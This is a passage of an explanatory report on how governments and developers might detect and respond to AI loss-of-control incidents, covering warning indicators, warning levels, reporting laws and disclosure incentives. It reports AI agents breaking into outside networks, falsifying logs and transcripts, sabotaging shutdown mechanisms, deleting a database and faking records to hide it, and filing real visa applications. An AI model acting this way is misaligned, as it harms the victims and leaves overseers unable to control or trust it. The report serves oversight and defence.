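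These are requirements, and it is not known whether anyone has built a working tool. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* places the programme at an early prototype stage, with 65 proposals assessed in October 2026. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that month that a human was currently in the loop for all of his agents' work. He was describing agents already in use, so his statement does not contradict the plans. He also said that the command would give the agents more autonomy as they proved themselves.

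If such a tool worked as planned, its victims would find little or no command and control traffic and could easily conclude that the agent had no operator. The best remaining evidence might be the "triggers" that operators can set in advance to define what and where to attack. An investigator who captured a copy before it erased itself might be able to read them, and a list of one country's military systems would be hard to explain as an accident. Restraint can also be a clue. Rid and Buchanan cite Richard Clarke, a former US counter-terrorism official, who thought Stuxnet felt as if Washington lawyers had written it because it checked its target so carefully before acting. But anyone can add such checks, and an agent that started without orders might carry over target rules from an earlier task.

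An autonomous weapon could also damage systems its operators never meant to touch. Hyrum Anderson, who heads the AI security firm Abundant, asks in Tom's Hardware whether an agent might pass through an American water utility because an adversary had hidden equipment there, and take down the utility too. The utility's investigators would find self-copying software with no visible controller. They might well suspect a foreign state or a runaway AI before their own army, which would have reasons to keep quiet.

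### The November 2026 outages

The earlier examples all involved an intruder, but in November 2026 many Americans suspected an attack where investigators found only faults. *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* (Sunnucks, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft, the payroll company Workday, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple, United Airlines and the NSA between November 12 and 17. The FAA's failure was by far the most disruptive. It stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours on Friday, November 13, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights.

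In a Fox News interview on November 16, Secretary of Homeland Security Markwayne Mullin said an unnamed technology expert had told him that "SI" was responsible for the recent outages. SI, short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) describes the theory as AI programs that write and repair their own code setting off a chain of changes that older systems cannot keep up with. Mullin also said that the incidents were unrelated and that he was 98% certain the country was not under cyberattack.

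The two statements are compatible, because the expert was describing an accident. To support the theory, someone would have had to find an AI program that changed something shortly before a system failed. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that Mullin named no such program and offered no technical evidence, and that his 98% figure was not a finding about any single incident. The FAA had introduced some AI tools days before the ground stop, which may have made the theory more believable, but the tools' supplier said they had not caused the stop.

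Mullin gave better reasons for ruling out an attack, though they were not conclusive. Nobody had claimed responsibility, but spies do not do so. Officials saw no "footprints" going in or out, but neither had some organisations that AI agents entered earlier in 2026. Officials also saw no suspicious traffic, which is stronger evidence against an attack that floods a network than against one that quietly changes a setting.

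The seven failures in six days, which also looked like too many to be a coincidence, are weak evidence of a common cause. Nobody seems to have published how often newsworthy outages happen, and reporters were probably quicker to report smaller failures after the ground stop. If such outages occur independently at an average of three a week, a week with seven or more comes up about 3% of the time, or nearly twice a year. At an average of two a week, it comes up about once in four years.

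The FAA case produced the best evidence because investigators could trace the trouble to particular devices. A contractor, L3Harris, was installing a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The Straits Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* reports that the network then received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted communications and radar feeds at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres. The attempts came from the FAA's own equipment at El Dorado and at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, although a denial-of-service attack would look similar. The network became stable when L3Harris blocked those two sites. This was close to an experimental test of the cause, since an attacker with a foothold elsewhere in the network could have carried on.

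Even so, the timing and the source did not rule out sabotage. The SolarWinds intruders had hidden their implant in a routine update, and someone could have tampered with a router before a technician installed it, so investigators needed to examine the routers. L3Harris took both to its laboratory in Florida, where, according to FOX 4's *FAA ground stop*, engineers from the FAA and the router makers Juniper and Cisco helped to test them. A contractor's laboratory is not an ideal place to investigate the contractor's work, but the FAA oversaw the tests, and the transportation secretary invited the FBI to attend.

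The companies' disagreement is also useful evidence against an intrusion. Juniper's owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, said the routers "did not fail" and that the device had worked as the installer configured it (IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*). L3Harris later blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Both companies' share prices had fallen, and either could have escaped much of the blame if there had been signs of an intruder, but neither reported any.

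In early December the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a preliminary explanation, which is quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. He said a technician had tried to install the device on October 21 and given up. When the technician tried again on November 13, he did not know that the fibre line he was connecting had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, which set off a flood of signals over a backup copper line. The failed attempt in October supports this account, because it shows that the site already had a problem weeks before the ground stop. It does not explain why the Amarillo router, which had been in place for about three weeks, was also involved, though the incompatibility that L3Harris describes might explain that.

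Much less is public about the other failures. JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug and Microsoft a problem with network capacity. These explanations are plausible, but they come only from the companies themselves. IBTimes UK found that neither the companies nor officials had reported any evidence of malicious AI. Bri Frost of the cybersecurity firm Cloud Range told Sunnucks that the first public statement after a failure almost always denies a cyberattack, usually before the investigation has finished, and that this reduces trust even when the denial proves right.

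The officials' denials also didn't rule out a runaway agent from an American company, because they covered only foreign actors. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said there was no indication of a foreign cyberattack, and Sunnucks reports that Mullin later told Congress he was 98% sure that no foreign actor was responsible. The evidence against a runaway American agent at the FAA came from the two routers and the technician's work, and most of it became public only after Mullin gave that figure.

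## Proposals for a national warning system

In November 2026, the absence of certain signs reassured Mullin, but those signs might also be absent if an AI agent were acting without anyone's control. Intelligence services that use the method known as "indications and warning" list the signs before a crisis, assign people to watch for them, and agree on what to do if one appears.

American intelligence services developed a method called indications and warning early in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and build-ups of military equipment. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which proposes using the method to watch for loss of control. An indicator is a sign that would matter if it appeared, and an indication is evidence that it has appeared.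 For example, "an army moves field hospitals to the border" is an indicator, and a satellite photograph of the hospitals there is an indication. An indicator of compromise, despite its name, would count as an indication because it comes from an intrusion that has already happened.

Even a good list of indications fails if analysts explain them away. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) gives the example of the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Israel had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations, but its intelligence services gave them too little weight because they assumed that Egypt would not attack before it had air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone. OpenAI's staff may have made a similar mistake on June 27, 2026, when they traced a port sweep to a hacking test and let the test continue.

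### Seven indicators, mostly visible to developers

The institute based its list largely on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts. The table's last column is an inference from who would hold the relevant records.

| Indicator | What the AI system does | Who would probably see it first |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate | Developer |
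| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to escape controls | Developer or the people targeted |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by lying or leaving things out | Developer or user |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Developer |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions, data or human help beyond its limits | Developer, victim, cloud company or carrier |
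| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training | Developer or user |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less truthful or less safe | Developer |

Of the seven indicators, only unauthorised resource acquisition would regularly leave traces on other people's networks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest looking for unexpected connections, unusual requests for permissions and attempts to send data out. Yet this indicator had the least evidence behind it. The paper claims that all seven had already appeared, but it assigns none of its eleven sets of observations to this one.

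Most of the eleven cases came from research. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, which nobody outside the laboratory could have detected. One clear exception was a coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025, against instructions, then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss. In the intrusions of summer 2026, agents stole credentials and used other organisations' machines, which was the missing evidence for resource acquisition.

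### Which warning level applied in summer 2026?

The institute also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. "Production" means a model is in real use rather than in research or testing.

| Level | Main conditions | Fit with summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere | Laboratory findings had already ruled this out |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests | Fits if an escape from a test still counts as part of the test |
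| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on one indicator | Fits if the intrusions were isolated |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across production incidents, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency or sophistication | Fits if the intrusions count as production incidents |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | Partly fits the Hugging Face intrusion |
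| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms broken, corrections ineffective, harm at scale | Does not fit, because OpenAI could stop its agents |

An official could place the Hugging Face intrusion at Level 1, 3 or 4. The lower levels depend on how people were using the model, regardless of what happened to outsiders. The agents were taking a test, so a literal reading puts the intrusion at Level 1, even though they broke into a real company. The Medicare intrusion is also hard to classify, because an internal model was answering a research question and was neither serving a customer nor taking a hacking test.

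The incident could be classed as Level 4 because the agents at Hugging Face showed at least three indicators. They acquired resources without permission, falsified some transcripts and arguably pursued a test score in a way OpenAI had not intended. They also did measurable harm. It is less clear whether they engaged in strategic concealment. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, but METR found only small falsifications, which it linked to the agents' belief that an automatic scorer would check their honesty. There were no widespread production incidents. The institute's definition leaves unclear whether a case must meet all the conditions for Level 4 or only one.

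Level 3 seems the most reasonable choice, because by September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all confirmed that their models had entered outside organisations' networks. That looks like a consistent pattern, even if many of the intrusions began in tests. But a careful reader could defend a lower or higher level, and the institute takes no position on the current one. Such room for disagreement is a serious weakness in a scale meant to trigger agreed responses.

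The scale also leaves out malicious use. An ARTEX agent that robs a bank on its operator's orders does not raise the level, however much damage it does. But its traces may look just like those of an agent that nobody controls, so whoever sets the level needs to know who, if anyone, gave the order.

### Signs on other people's networks

The earlier cases suggest some network indicators that would fill the gap in the institute's list.

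| Sign | Who could record it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder repeatedly answers unfamiliar errors with suitable new commands within seconds | Victim, security firm, honeypot operator | An agent working for a criminal or spy |
| An AI developer's test machines connect to outside systems that are not in the test plan | Developer, or its carrier if it has the plan | A software update or a badly configured test |
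| A file the size of a model leaves a machine that stores one, for an unknown address | Developer, cloud company | A new backup service, or a human thief |
| Several hijacked accounts start renting AI processors and exchanging data | Cloud companies | Criminals who resell computing time |
| Implants in unrelated networks take orders from the same relay or public web page | Carriers, website operators | An ordinary botnet |
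| The activity continues after the suspected operator has shut down its agents | Victims and operator together | A second intruder, or an operator who is lying |

Only continued activity after a shutdown bears directly on loss of control. The other signs would show that an AI agent was active, or that someone was assembling what an escaped AI system would need. Each organisation would see only part of the activity, so a national centre would have to compare their reports.

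False alarms could easily overwhelm such a centre. Suppose that 10,000 organisations each send it one false report a year, or about 27 a day. If there is one real incident a year and it produces a single report, only about one report in 10,000 is genuine. The centre could instead wait until three reports on the same day name the same trace, such as an address. If each false report names one of 1,000 traces at random, there are 2,925 ways to choose three of the day's 27 reports, and each set of three matches with a probability of 1/1,000². The expected number of false matches is

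2,925 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.003 per day,

or about one a year.

The rule works only if the false reports are independent, as with the paired detectors described earlier. It would also miss an agent that entered only one organisation, and the centre would have no reports to compare if the victims noticed nothing.

### Who should detect, report and escalate

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that detection depended on developers, who test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. Independent evaluators checked little of this work. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use, and people can modify an open-weight model without anyone monitoring the result. Governments and developers did not agree on the best warning signs and had set no clear threshold for triggering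 an emergency response to an incident.

RAND recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers would improve their tests and would write and rehearse escalation procedures. Governments would consider making incident reports mandatory. They would also protect employees who disclose problems and improve information sharing, including about who has large amounts of computing power.

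The 2026 cases support RAND's diagnosis, since several victims learned of an intrusion only from the developer. But most of these remedies depend on the developer noticing something first. Tracking computing power would be more useful against an AI system that had already escaped, because its developer might no longer have any record of what it was doing.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) leaves detection and verification out of its framework, although the choice of response depends on both. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, Gruetzemacher recommends measures that authorities escalate step by step. If control has failed by accident, for example because many agents are interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic interventions like trading halts on a stock exchange. Responders would therefore need to know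 early whether they were facing an adversary. In July 2026, investigators could judge this only from the agents' own records.

Gruetzemacher argues that the response should still work when detection is poor. That is plausible for circuit-breakers, because a mistaken halt costs little. For example, a brief network halt might cost $1 million if the alarm is false and save $50 million if it is genuine. The halt is then worthwhile if the probability p that the alarm is genuine satisfies 50p > 1 − p, or p > 1/51, about 2%. If a mistaken shutdown would cost as much as a justified one would save, p must exceed 50%. Gruetzemacher's most severe class includes shutting down power supplies, which would need far better evidence than most of the network signs could provide.

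Detection also matters after containment. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system may have left dormant copies on other devices, so restoring the network too early could let the AI restart. Such copies would be as hard to find as the dormant worm that the Slammer researchers feared.

### Legal duties to report incidents

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

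California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under these definitions, OpenAI probably did not have to report the Medicare intrusion, and whether the Hugging Face intrusion had to be reported is open to dispute.

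New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, does not take effect until January 1, 2027. A deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident cannot shorten the time before discovery, which was up to 54 days in the Medicare case.

The United States has no comparable federal duty, though officials have talked as if it did. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models.

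President Trump created that task force on October 4, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that on October 17 the task force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory. Its recommendations are due in February 2027. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that on November 4 the task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, was still promising to publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI developers.

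Voluntary measures have moved faster. By early December, the companies that signed a White House accord in September had promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that they also want an independent committee to meet by January 31, 2027, to assess their compliance. The auditors could see evidence that the victim of a break-in cannot, but the companies choose and pay them.

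### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China announced on September 25 and 26 that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. It would be more limited than the back channel that participants in RAND's exercise wanted. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which agree on the channel but do not define an incident.

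Experts VOA interviewed disagreed on the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to require companies to report to it, because it cannot pass on a warning it has not received.

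*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China were establishing the channel. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When Trump met Xi Jinping in China that month, the result Bessent described concerned human control of military decisions, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that even that did not appear in any written statement. The channel therefore seems to be an agreement in principle, with no public evidence that it is working.

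### What intelligence officials have said

At a conference in August 2026, Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that autonomous agents might increasingly carry out large cyberattacks. He was also worried about the agencies' own agents, because about 600 organisations connect to the main top-secret intelligence network and an agent without clear limits could affect many of them. ExecutiveGov reports that his counterpart at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, Mark Chatelain, described efforts to use AI to find threats in network telemetry and respond within microseconds. Neither official described a national watch for AI systems that have escaped.

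Graves proposes that each intelligence agency appoint an AI counterintelligence officer to watch its own systems. The officer would check which data each AI agent had used, which reports it had helped write and whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high. Like staff with security clearances, the agents would face regular rechecks. If one proved unreliable, the officer would work out which reports and decisions it had influenced. Graves expects most anomalies to have innocent explanations.

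She bases her proposal on the case of the trusted insider. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the FBI for more than two decades, and the bureau caught him with evidence from a Russian source after its routine monitoring had failed. The proposal would not detect an outside agent breaking in, but it could protect the warning system itself if a national centre used AI to sort its reports. An unreliable agent could leave out or downgrade the most important report, and the analysts might never know the report existed.

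### Secrecy, privacy and developers' candour

Some information is available without a developer's cooperation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has collected AI incidents from publicly available material. The institute's example of the deleted database also came from a public collection, the AI Incident Database. Such collections can reveal patterns across companies, but they include only what somebody noticed and made public. Apparently, nothing about the Medicare intrusion was public before OpenAI contacted Services Australia. The number of entries can also rise just because people are paying more attention.

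Intelligence services could add evidence they have collected themselves, but they may refuse to disclose it, as the NSA apparently did with its list of foreign hackers' tools. If a government raised the warning level on secret evidence, companies would have to decide whether to disconnect important systems without being able to check the reason. Publishing the exact traces would help companies, but intruders could read them too. A centre could publish the level and the general reasons while sharing the traces only with selected companies. That would leave out any victims that were not selected, as Anthropic's private sharing did in 2025.

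Closer monitoring would also affect lawful users. AI companies already search some customers' conversations for abuse, and a national system might press them to search more and pass on the results. If a provider with 100 million users flagged only 0.01% of them, investigators would receive the conversations of 10,000 people, nearly all innocent and many probably security researchers. The centre could intrude less by sending companies a specific trace and receiving only the matching records, with a court order required for anything more. But companies would then find only activity that matched a known trace.

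The hardest problem is that a developer may have good reasons not to report an intrusion by its own AI. Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Holding companies responsible may encourage them to prevent intrusions, but it also makes admitting to one riskier. In November his task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from the software company Emergent.

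Suppose that reporting an intrusion costs a company $10 million, and that hiding it costs $100 million if someone finds out. A company that cares only about money will report if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 10%. If such a limit halved the cost of reporting, that threshold would fall to 5%. But neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed Claude's intrusion, so the real chance of discovery may be below even 5%. Better detection by victims, carriers and cloud companies would raise that chance and give the authorities some evidence to check a company's report against.
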